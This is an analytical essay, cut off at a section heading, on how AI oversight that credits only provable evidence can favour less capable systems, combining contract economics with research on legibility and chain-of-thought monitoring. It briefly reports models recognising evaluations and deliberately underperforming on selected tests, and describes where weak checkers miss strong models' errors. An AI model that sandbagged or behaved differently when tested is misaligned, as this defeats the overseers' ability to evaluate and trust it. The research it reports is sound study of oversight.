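# When Oversight Rewards Verifiable but Less Capable AI Systems

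## What it means for oversight to count only what can be proved

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Regulators, courts, insurers and corporate buyers depend on it because they rarely build the systems they have to judge. They work from evidence supplied by others and set rules about which evidence counts. These rules can favour a weaker system over a better one if the weaker system comes with the required documentation.

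Suppose a health regulator must choose between two AI systems that check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. System V causes 10 serious harms per 100,000 uses, and its developer can prove it. System C probably causes 6. Its developer bases that estimate on internal tests, long experience with the model, and the opinion of engineers who have watched it work, but cannot turn this evidence into proof that the regulator accepts. The regulator's rule is to approve whichever system has the lowest proven rate of harm. C has no proven rate, so the regulator approves V. If the estimate for C is right, patients suffer four more serious harms per 100,000 uses than they would have with C, even though nobody broke a rule or acted carelessly.

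### The terms

An assurance regime is the set of rules, tests and institutions that determine what evidence a system needs before anyone may use, buy or insure it. It can be a statute or, on a smaller scale, an insurer's questionnaire or a hospital's purchasing checklist.

Credited evidence means the kinds of evidence that a given regime accepts, which vary widely. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) compares several regimes. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool that has not had a recent bias audit. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. A system with an excellent record in use but no way of giving reasons would look good to a regulator who counts crashes and unacceptable to one who enforces credit law. C's trouble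 is therefore partly a mismatch with one regulator's rule, and another regime might readily approve the same system.

A fact is verifiable if it can be proved to a third party who must act on the proof, such as a court, regulator or auditor. Economists call a fact observable but not verifiable when the people involved know it but cannot prove it to whoever enforces the rule. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of private prisons, whose contracts with US governments cover food, hygiene and health care at length but leave large gaps on the guards' use of force and the quality of the staff. The warden and the prisoners presumably know plenty about both. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which applies this branch of economics to AI design, adds that contract writers leave out whatever enforcers cannot verify at a reasonable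 cost. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer can sometimes increase it by spending more.

Legible means open to being followed and checked by a person or a weaker model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, made the idea precise with language models that solve school maths problems. A larger model, the prover, writes out a solution, and a smaller one, the verifier, judges whether it is correct. The prover counts as legible to the verifier if two conditions hold, at least approximately:

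- Completeness: the prover gives correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a model of the same kind as the prover that is trying to fool it.

Soundness is the harder condition. A wrong answer that gets past the checker is a failure of legibility, however clear the prose. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from explanation. An explanation describes, accurately or not, how the model reasoned, while a legible solution lets the reader check the answer regardless of how the model reached it. A model trained with their method reached 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct, although *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports a method that avoids the loss.

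A system can be legible or verifiable without being both. The proof for V might come from a long, well-documented record, even if V produces no readable reasoning. Readable reasoning doesn't help C's application if the regulator gives no credit for it.

Capability is how well a system performs the task people use it for, including how well it avoids harmful errors. By this definition, C is the more capable system if its developer is right. A system's capability depends on the task. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer on one complex managerial problem. Proof that a system checks prescriptions well is weak evidence of how well it would write them.

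Net safety is the total expected harm under a rule, including both harm from the systems in use and harm that an excluded system would have prevented. In the example the total is 10 per 100,000, and C would have prevented four of those ten. Nobody can identify those four from the hospital's incident log, which lists them as ordinary errors by V. The same accounting applies if the regulator rejects both V and C. If pharmacists then went on checking by hand, with 15 serious harms per 100,000 prescriptions, the total would be 15, even though no AI system had hurt anyone. Konrad and colleagues make this point against blanket prohibition, which ignores the fields where AI does better than the available alternatives.

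### Safe, known to be safe, provably safe

Discussions of AI oversight often conflate three facts about a system: whether it is safe, whether its maker knows that it is safe, and whether an outsider can establish that it is. A system is safe if it causes little harm, even if no one has checked. A small firm that has never measured its product's error rate could, by luck, be selling a very safe product without knowing it.

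C's developer believes that C is safe but cannot prove it. The example says "probably" because belief is weaker than knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why developers' internal evaluations of the most advanced systems tend to fall short. Developers do not fully understand the risks of what they build, and their commercial incentives discourage caution. Proof can also mislead, since a certificate can rest on a bad measure. The UK government cites a finding that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

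Insiders at the large AI companies know far more than outsiders can establish, and recent attempts to close this gap have been modest. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees,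 and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Access to Slack matters because much of what a company knows about its own system is in such conversations, and assessors cannot vouch for that information without seeing it.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but can rule out material deception by the company at the top level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The evidence about even the best-audited AI systems therefore depends partly on what the company tells auditors.

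### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about an AI system comes in five main kinds, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of internals | How the system arrives at an output, including some faults that tests miss | That its behaviour is acceptable in a given use |
| Records of the development process | That the developer took recognised precautions | That the resulting system works well |
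| Pre-release tests | The error rate on the cases tested | Behaviour in conditions unlike the test |
| Formal proof | That a stated property holds in every case the proof covers | That the stated property is the one that matters |
| Field outcomes | The harm that occurred in real use | Anything before release, or rare harms until use is heavy |

Inspection of internals means looking at the computations inside a model. It appeals to regulators because it seems to get at the source of the model's behavior. Konrad and colleagues argue that it is not enough on its own. They cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues in which a model gave wrong answers even though the relevant information was present inside it. The study found a 53-point gap between how well the model's internal representations registered a hazard and how well its output reflected it.

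Process records are the easiest evidence to collect and the most indirect. An auditor can confirm that a developer reviewed its training data, disclosed conflicts of interest and kept its test results reproducible. These practices make a good system more likely, but records of them don't measure the system itself.

Tests can measure how an AI system will behave in use, but only within limits. Conditions in use drift away from those in the test, and advanced models can often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues, whom Konrad and colleagues cite, asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Other researchers have shown that language models can deliberately do badly on selected tests when prompted or trained to. A good test score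 is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour in use than it would be for a bridge or a drug.

Formal proof offers a narrow kind of certainty. A proof could show that the prescription software never lets through a dose above a set limit, but not that the limit is correct.

Outcome evidence from the field comes closest to what everyone wants to know, but it arrives late, and only heavy use produces much of it. Suppose the regulator allowed C a trial of 100,000 uses and counted exactly the 6 harms that its developer predicted. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 6 runs from about 2 to 13, so the trial could not rule out that C is as harmful as V, or worse. With 300,000 uses and 18 harms, the interval narrows to roughly 3.6 to 9.5 per 100,000, which is enough to show that C is less harmful than V. But C needs some form of approval before it can be used 300,000 times, and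 regimes don't reliably collect this evidence after approval either. According to a 2024 review cited by Konrad and colleagues, only 62 of 692 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had documents that contained a prospective study of the device in use.

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as an aspiration. The company concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds new complexity.

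### Why regimes insist on proof

If a regulator relaxed the rule because of these blind spots and took the word of developers with good reputations, it could end up approving more harmful systems than C. Suppose the developer of a System D also claims 6 harms per 100,000, but the true rate is 30. The applications for C and D are identical on paper, so a regulator who approves C on trust has no principled ground for refusing D.

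D's developer has good reason to apply. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a product ships on time. They also expect adverse selection, in which dishonest or careless sellers drive out good ones, because responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious competitors can make similar claims and spend less. If oversight accepts claims without proof, D undercuts C and systems like D fill the market. Even a developer that never lies may have convinced itself that an optimistic number is right.

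Outside checking can also make systems safer directly. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models before release, which the developers then dealt with. A developer who expects this scrutiny has a reason to look for faults earlier. A regime that took claims on trust would lose both this benefit and its protection against D.

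Regulators also have to justify their decisions to courts, the public and the applicants who lost. V's developer would have a fair complaint if the regulator passed over a proven rate of 10 for an unproven 6. Buyers face similar but milder pressure. The legal standard of care for using advanced AI is unsettled, so a hospital that buys a system today may have to defend the purchase after an accident, and an independent audit lets it show that it took reasonable care. The hospital has a sound reason to want proof, but that reason is only loosely connected to safety, because the file on V protects the hospital in court even if C would have injured fewer patients.

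Demands for evidence are likely to grow. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligent systems become and require safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anyone who enforces such a scheme will have to decide what evidence is enough to show that a safeguard works.

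A regulator that insists on proof keeps out both D and C. Whether this improves safety overall depends partly on how many Cs there are for every D among the applicants the regulator cannot tell apart, and on how much harm each would do or prevent. It also depends on whether C's developer could obtain proof without making C worse, and whether the regulator could accept another kind of evidence that D would fail to produce.

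## What contract economics says about rewarding only what can be proved

Since the 1980s, contract economists have studied what to do when an enforcer can act on only part of what matters, a problem much like the health regulator's. Their results apply fairly directly to regulation. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, point out that one can read any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract.

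A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what each party must do in every situation that may arise. Sometimes this is because nobody thought of the situation, and sometimes because a court couldn't verify whether a party had complied. For example, a clause requiring a developer to "test with care" has little force if no judge can tell careful from careless testing.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

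Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the asset's owner. Suppose a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, whoever owns the press decides.

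Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides can bargain freely once the news arrives, so the second run goes ahead whoever owns the press. But ownership can discourage useful investment before then. Suppose the publisher could spend 60 on publicity that would create a second run worth 100. The publisher would do so if it owned the press. If the printer owns the press and can bargain for half the gain, the publisher gets back only 50, so it doesn't buy the publicity. Giving the press to the publisher would solve this problem but weaken the printer's incentives. Hart also developed this result with the economist John Moore. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise it as giving control to the party whose decisions not specified in the contract matter more to the joint value.

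An AI developer normally owns its model, so it decides whatever the conditions of approval leave open, such as how hard to look for rare errors. Grossman and Hart suggest in passing that even the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, which stays with the owner. Outsiders would then learn only what the owner chooses to show them. A regulator could ask for some control of its own, such as the right to suspend a system or to inspect records that nobody listed in advance. Such powers matter most when the written conditions leave many decisions open.

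### The multitask model

Regulators seldom own the systems they judge, so they influence developers mainly through what they reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing, and argued that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

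A small example shows how. The developer of a prescription checker can put effort into two kinds of work:

- e₁ is verifiable effort, such as running documented tests and keeping records.
- e₂ is effort that no outsider can confirm, such as chasing up an odd complaint from a pharmacist until somebody understands it.

The regime pays a reward of β for each unit of e₁, perhaps through easier approval or higher sales. It pays nothing for e₂, but the developer's engineers care about patients and get a satisfaction worth 1 from each unit. The two efforts together cost the developer

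(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + 0.5·e₁·e₂.

The last term makes the efforts substitutes: the more the team does of one, the more an extra unit of the other costs. The developer therefore picks e₁ and e₂ to maximise βe₁ + e₂ minus this cost. It raises each effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

- β = e₁ + 0.5e₂
- 1 = e₂ + 0.5e₁

Solving them gives e₁ = (β − 0.5)/0.75 and e₂ = (1 − 0.5β)/0.75. Suppose a unit of unverifiable work helps patients three times as much as a unit of documented work, so safety is e₁ + 3e₂.

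| Reward β | Verifiable effort e₁ | Unverifiable effort e₂ | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the reward rises from 0.5 to 2, the developer goes from doing no documented work to doing a great deal of it, and safety falls by a third. Safety falls because the second condition implies that e₂ = 1 − 0.5e₁, so each extra unit of documented work displaces half a unit of undocumented work. Patients gain 1 unit of safety from the extra documented work but lose 1.5 units from the undocumented work it displaces.

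A pass mark has the same effect as the regulator paying by the unit, if the developer still wants to sell the product. A rule requiring e₁ = 1 lowers e₂ to 0.5 and safety to 2.5, even though every inspection would show an improvement.

A large enough reward eventually restores safety. Once β reaches 2, the developer has stopped the unverifiable work, so further documented work displaces nothing. Safety then rises again, returning to 3 when β reaches 3. But the developer's effort now costs 4.5, compared with 0.5 at the start, for the same level of safety.

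Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward in general. If B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of an extra unit of each effort, C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each effort becomes more costly, and C₁₂ measures how much one raises the cost of the other, then the best reward on the measurable effort is

β = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The denominator is always positive, so noise and risk can shrink the reward but can't change its sign. The sign depends on the numerator, which in the example is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. A negative reward means the employer would like to tax the visible effort. But the formula holds only where the agent does some of both kinds of work. Effort in the example can't fall below zero, so a tax would do no better than paying nothing.

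### The assumptions behind the result

The prediction reverses under ordinary changes to the example. The table below gives the level of safety at the same three rewards, with one assumption changed in each row.

| Version of the example | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 2.67 | 2 |
| Neither effort affects the other's cost | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Each effort makes the other cheaper (last cost term is −0.5·e₁·e₂) | 6.33 | 8 | 11.33 |
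| Unverifiable effort counts 1.5 times as much, not 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| The developer has no motive of its own for e₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Only the original version gives the regulator a reason to limit rewards for documents. If the two efforts are complements, rewarding documents also produces more of the work that nobody can check. This is plausible for some kinds of evidence. A team that has to log every error may notice the strange ones more easily, and engineers who write down how a test works sometimes discover that the test is flawed. Filling in forms that nobody on the team will read is more likely to be a substitute for that work.

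The last row is just as important, because a reward can crowd out good work only if the developer was already doing some. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that teachers would teach some higher-order skills without a bonus. A regulator who thinks most developers cut every corner they can should worry much less about multitasking than one who thinks most already take care, and the two could write opposite rules even if both accept the model.

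Holmstrom and Milgrom use an extreme case of their model to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though late completion is common and miserable for homeowners, and commercial building contracts often include one. In this case, the contractor will do a moderate amount of work for a fixed fee and can shift attention freely between speed and qualities such as courtesy and care over details. The job is worthless without some of those qualities. Any bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's attention to speed and ruin the job, so the best contract has no bonus. Commercial buyers can use one because they can specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that homeowners keep changing their minds about the design and each change would void the deadline.

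Other evidence fits the model. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of independent agents on commission. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees of the same chain keep at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales. These patterns show what firms do when quality is hard to measure and they can choose their own contracts, but not how much quality a regulator loses by rewarding the wrong thing.

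The model also suggests a remedy that doesn't change the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, and give strong incentives only to the person in the first. An AI developer could likewise have a separate team produce the regulator's evidence, so that the engineers who investigate strange errors don't have to spend time on it. This works only to the extent that the two teams don't compete for the same budget and the evidence team can work without constantly interrupting the engineers.

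### Cutting what the contract does not mention

In the multitask model, good work is lost because the developer puts its effort into other tasks. Hart and his co-authors studied suppliers who deliberately look for savings that lower quality without breaching the contract. They compared a private contractor who controls a facility, such as a prison, with a public employee who needs the government's permission to change anything. Both can look for ways to cut costs or improve quality, and their efforts are observable but not verifiable.

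Suppose a cut in staffing would save 100, do 80 worth of damage to quality, and take 50 worth of the manager's effort to arrange. Society would lose 30. If the manager is a contractor, he keeps the full saving and comes out 50 ahead, so the cut happens. If he is a government employee, he has to bargain with a government that counts the damage. That leaves only 20 to share, which isn't worth 50 of effort.

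Contractors in the model also do too little to improve quality. An improvement outside the contract earns them nothing until the government agrees to a new price, and the two sides then split the gain. If an improvement is worth 80 and takes effort worth 50, the contractor would get only 40 and so doesn't make it. Public employees' incentives to improve quality are at best equally weak, and weaker if the government can replace them and keep their ideas. Private provision therefore always costs less in the model, but its quality can be higher or lower.

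Whether to use a private supplier depends on how much damage it can do without breaching the contract. With rubbish collection the damage is probably trivial, so Hart and colleagues favour private firms. Weapons could fail badly if a manufacturer cut corners, but the government can write performance requirements and check that the weapons meet them. Prisons are a harder case because, as the earlier example of force and staffing suggested, some of the worst failures are also the hardest to rule out in a contract.

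The accreditation of American prisons shows how a long rulebook can still leave these gaps. In the 1990s the American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons. An accredited prison had to meet all 38 of the mandatory ones and 90 percent of the rest. Some standards, such as those on food, set minimum levels of quality, but most dealt with process. These typically required a prison to have a written policy on a subject without specifying what the policy should be.

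Data on whether such gaps lowered quality were scarce. Hart and colleagues cite a Tennessee state review of one private and two public prisons over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public ones, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state nevertheless rated all three prisons highly and played down the difference because the prisons may have recorded incidents differently. More conscientious reporting makes a prison look more violent, and three prisons are too few to settle the question.

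Most of the accreditation standards correspond to the process records that an AI developer might submit for approval. A developer whose approval depends on having a written testing policy can save money by testing less thoroughly under the same policy. The weapons case is more encouraging because it suggests that the problem shrinks wherever a regulator can test performance directly.

### Leaving provable terms open

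Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that it is often a mistake for a contract to specify everything a court can check, because when some aspects of performance are unverifiable, it can be best to leave verifiable ones unspecified as well.

Suppose a hospital is buying a prescription checker and could commit to a five-year contract, the length of which is fully verifiable. Its pharmacists can tell within a few months whether the vendor takes their complaints seriously, but they could never prove it to a judge. If the hospital leaves renewal open, it can drop a vendor that ignores them. A five-year commitment would remove that option, which is the hospital's only means of rewarding good service that it can see but cannot prove. The vendor would know this and have less reason to take complaints seriously.

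This differs from the multitask argument, in which the employer weakens a reward so that it won't distort the agent's effort. Here the hospital keeps its discretion, so it can respond to conduct that could not be proved in court. But it could also abuse an open term by threatening not to renew simply to get a lower price, and a vendor who fears that may invest less in the relationship from the start.

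Private buyers can use this kind of discretion more easily than public regulators. A regulator that refuses to renew a licence merely because its staff distrust the developer will probably lose the appeal. The regulators with the most power over AI systems may therefore be the least able to act on what they know but can't prove.

### Whether unverifiable facts are really out of reach

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenged the foundations of the theory. Economists had often explained incomplete contracts by the difficulty of foreseeing and describing future events, but their models also assumed that the parties could work out how much they expected to gain or lose. Maskin and Tirole proved that, under certain conditions, such parties can do as well as if they could describe everything in advance, by signing a contract about payoffs and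 filling in the physical details later.

The difficulty is getting the parties to fill in the details truthfully. In Maskin and Tirole's scheme, one party reports which options turned out to be available and what each is worth to both sides. The other party may challenge the report, and large fines make both lying and frivolous challenges unprofitable. Suppose the first party claims that an option is worth £100 to her, and the second thinks she is exaggerating. He can make her choose between the option and £90 in cash. If she takes the cash, the court learns that her claim was false without finding out what the option is worth.

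A regulator might try to use a similar device to learn facts it cannot check. It would need someone who knows the facts and stands to gain from contradicting the developer. The theorem assumes that both parties learn the truth, but before System C is approved, even its developer has only a probable estimate. A hospital that had used C for a year would know much more. The scheme is therefore more promising for settling disputes about systems already in use than for deciding which systems to approve.

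The theorem also leaves out the standard case in which nobody can verify an agent's effort. Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a widget that comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if the worker didn't. The buyer doesn't care about the colour. The parties could have written a contract that paid for blue widgets if they had foreseen the colours. Otherwise, no clever questioning afterwards can recover the colour, because it doesn't affect what either of them wants. The worker's pay then has to depend on the widget's quality, which depends partly on luck.

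Much evidence of careful AI development resembles the colour of the widget. A record of abandoned experiments may be worthless to a hospital but very informative about how hard the developer looked for faults. A regulator that wants such evidence has to name it in advance, so it can't ask for signs of care it hasn't thought of.

Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of writing and enforcing contracts matter in practice. They object that the models rely on these costs without explaining why rational parties don't get round them. This criticism weakens any general claim that a regulator can't use unverifiable facts, but it is less useful to a regulator who must decide about C this month.

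### Paying for proof

Most models treat a fact as either verifiable or not. Kvaløy and Olsen (2009), in *Endogenous Verifiability and Relational Contracting*, assume instead that the parties know only the probability that a court can verify the agent's output. The principal can raise that probability by spending more on drafting the contract, which raises the question of who will pay for verifiability.

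C's developer may not pay for a trial, even if C is as good as the developer believes. Suppose that approval would be worth £10 million to the developer, and that a £4 million trial has a 30 percent chance of producing proof that the regulator accepts. The developer's expected gain is £3 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it drops the idea. If the harms that C would prevent are worth another £20 million to patients, the expected benefit to everyone is £9 million and the trial is well worth its cost. The developer ignores most of that benefit because patients don't pay it for preventing harm. A regulator or a health service could fund the trial without lowering the standard of proof.

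However, cheaper verification doesn't always strengthen incentives. In Kvaløy and Olsen (2012), *Incentive provision when contracting is costly*, the chance that a court enforces a contract again depends on how much the parties spend on it, and higher contracting costs can strengthen incentives. This might happen because a principal who finds drafting expensive can spend less on it and promise a larger bonus. To an agent who doesn't mind risk, a bonus of 20 that a court enforces half the time is worth as much as a certain bonus of 10. The equivalent in regulation would be uncertain checks backed by larger prizes or penalties.

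### Why good developers do not simply reveal themselves

Another reply is that C's developer should need no encouragement to prove that C is safe. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers of good products will disclose their quality voluntarily, because buyers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

Suppose four AI systems cause 6, 10, 20 and 30 serious harms per 100,000 uses. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it for free, but cannot fake it. If no developer disclosed, a buyer who knew the four figures but not which system each belonged to would expect 16.5 harms from any of them. The developers with 6 and 10 are below that average, so they disclose. The buyer now expects 25 from a developer that stays silent, so the developer with 20 discloses too. The buyer can then infer that the remaining system causes 30.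 Economists call this process unravelling.

Disclosure stops early if proof costs money. Suppose a developer gains £1 million in sales for each harm it removes from the buyer's estimate, and proof costs £6 million. The first two developers still disclose. The developer with 20 harms would gain only £5 million by separating itself from the one with 30, so it stays silent and the buyer can't tell the two apart.

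The consequences are worse if some good developers cannot obtain proof at any price. Suppose there are many systems, the four rates are equally common, and half the developers at each rate cannot prove their rate. Buyers can no longer take silence as proof of a high harm rate. Only developers who have a rate of 6 or 10 and can prove it will disclose, and buyers expect about 19 harms per 100,000 from everyone else. C and D both get that estimate, so the buyer sensibly prefers V, with its proven 10.

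Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related theory, in which people show their quality by doing something difficult or expensive. In the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers pay educated workers more, even though the education teaches nothing useful, because able workers find it easier to acquire. The signal works only if it is sufficiently easier for good applicants to acquire than for bad ones. The same condition is a useful test of any demand for proof. The demand sorts developers by safety if safe systems are easier to document than dangerous ones, but by simplicity if ease of documentation depends on how simple a system is, whatever harm it does.

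### From an agent's effort to a buyer's choice

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought much of this economics into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In their comparison, the AI system is the agent, and its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, takes the place of the contract. Designers can't write a complete reward function for many of the same reasons that lawyers can't write a complete contract. They conclude that designers should expect misspecified rewards and design around them.

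They apply the multitask model to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but finds it hard to reward the car for making room for other drivers. A strong reward for arriving quickly may then make the car inconsiderate, so weakening that reward can improve its driving overall. To cover what the reward still leaves out, they look to how society fills gaps in human contracts. A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because courts, customs and a sense of shame supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. They propose research into systems that can work out what the surrounding community would condemn.

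In all of this, a principal shapes the behaviour of one agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not extend the analysis to a buyer who chooses between finished systems. The difference matters because a hospital comparing V with C isn't redirecting anyone's effort. Both systems already exist, and buying one won't make the other safer or more dangerous.

The worked example's arithmetic still applies if e₁ and e₂ are qualities that the systems already have. Suppose V has 2 units of verifiable quality and no unverifiable quality, while C has 1 unit of unverifiable quality and no verifiable quality. Safety is then 2 for V and 3 for C. A buyer who scores only verifiable quality picks V. The loss of safety is the same as in the multitask model, even though no developer has changed its behaviour.

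Moving the argument from effort to choice also makes it depend on how the two kinds of quality vary together across the available systems. The engineers' private motives no longer matter, nor does whether one kind of work makes the other harder for a single team. With the weights used here, choosing the more verifiable system lowers safety only if that system gives up more than a third of a unit of unverifiable quality for each extra unit of verifiable quality. If the developers who keep the best records also do the best work that nobody can check, a buyer who reads only the records will still choose the safest system.

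## Whether more capable AI systems are harder to verify

A rule that credits only proof keeps out better systems only if better systems tend to be harder to prove safe. If C's developer could document its system as easily as V's, the regulator would approve C and patients would lose nothing. The evidence on whether capability and verifiability conflict comes mostly from language models and small image classifiers, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of checking a study measures.

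### Following a stronger model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, gives a checker more to examine than the answer alone. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how useful strong models' traces are to weaker models. The study used 84,396 traces from 12 open models working on 5,000 competition maths problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test.

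They call their measure transfer utility and compute it as follows:

1. Take a trace that led the strong model to the right answer, and cut it off after the first few sentences.
2. Give the question and the partial trace to a weak model, and let it finish the problem.
3. Record whether the weak model gets the right answer.
4. Repeat with longer and longer portions of the trace, and average the results.

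If a weak model fails with a quarter of the trace but succeeds with a half, three quarters and all of it, the trace scores 0.75. A trace whose decisive step comes only at the end scores 0.25. The weak models were Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, the larger of the two, which has 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The table shows eight of the 12 models.

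| Model | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

Across all 36 pairs of model and dataset, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, where −1 would mean that the more accurate model always had the less useful traces. The correlation was still −0.37 after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for the length of the traces.

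This correlation is less certain than its published 95 percent confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 suggests. The interval comes from resampling traces, so it doesn't account for there being only 12 models. Combining the datasets also makes the correlation stronger. The models averaged 83 percent on the maths problems, where the weak models had to produce an answer, and 50 percent on the science questions, where the weak models could guess from four options. That difference would push the correlation below zero even if accuracy and legibility were unrelated within each dataset. The scores that Roytburg and colleagues publish give rank correlations of only about −0.25 within maths, −0.13 within science and −0.06 within logic, and 12 models are too few to distinguish any of these from zero. The study is good evidence that legibility doesn't rise with accuracy, but weak evidence that accuracy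 reduces legibility.

Some of the more accurate models were exceptions and also ranked high in transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, but part of its lead came from partial traces that already stated the answer. Without those traces, it fell to sixth on maths, ninth on science and fourth on logic. DeepSeek-R1 is a stronger exception because it was fourth in accuracy and stayed in the top three for transfer utility on every dataset after the same correction.

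Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether a trace had reached the right answer. On maths, traces from models with higher transfer utility were much easier to check. When a weak model flagged one of these traces as wrong, the flag was more often correct. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were hard to check. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed errors and false alarms, Phi-3-Mini scored 0.83 on errors the researchers had planted in GPT-OSS-120B's traces, but only 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, it scored 0.90 and 0.85. On the science questions, transfer utility made no difference once the researchers allowed for length. Checking those answers takes scientific knowledge that the weak models don't have, however well the trace is written.

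GPT-OSS-120B scores close to 100 percent under a different definition of legibility. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate traces that led to correct answers on difficult questions. The ratings measured whether a person could follow the text and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7 percent on the first and 96.7 percent on the second.

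Both results can be true, because a capable reader can follow a terse proof that a beginner can't. A regulator with expert staff, or a strong AI system of its own, might have little trouble checking GPT-OSS-120B, while one that screens applications with small, cheap models would find it among the hardest to check.

### Errors that are harder to catch

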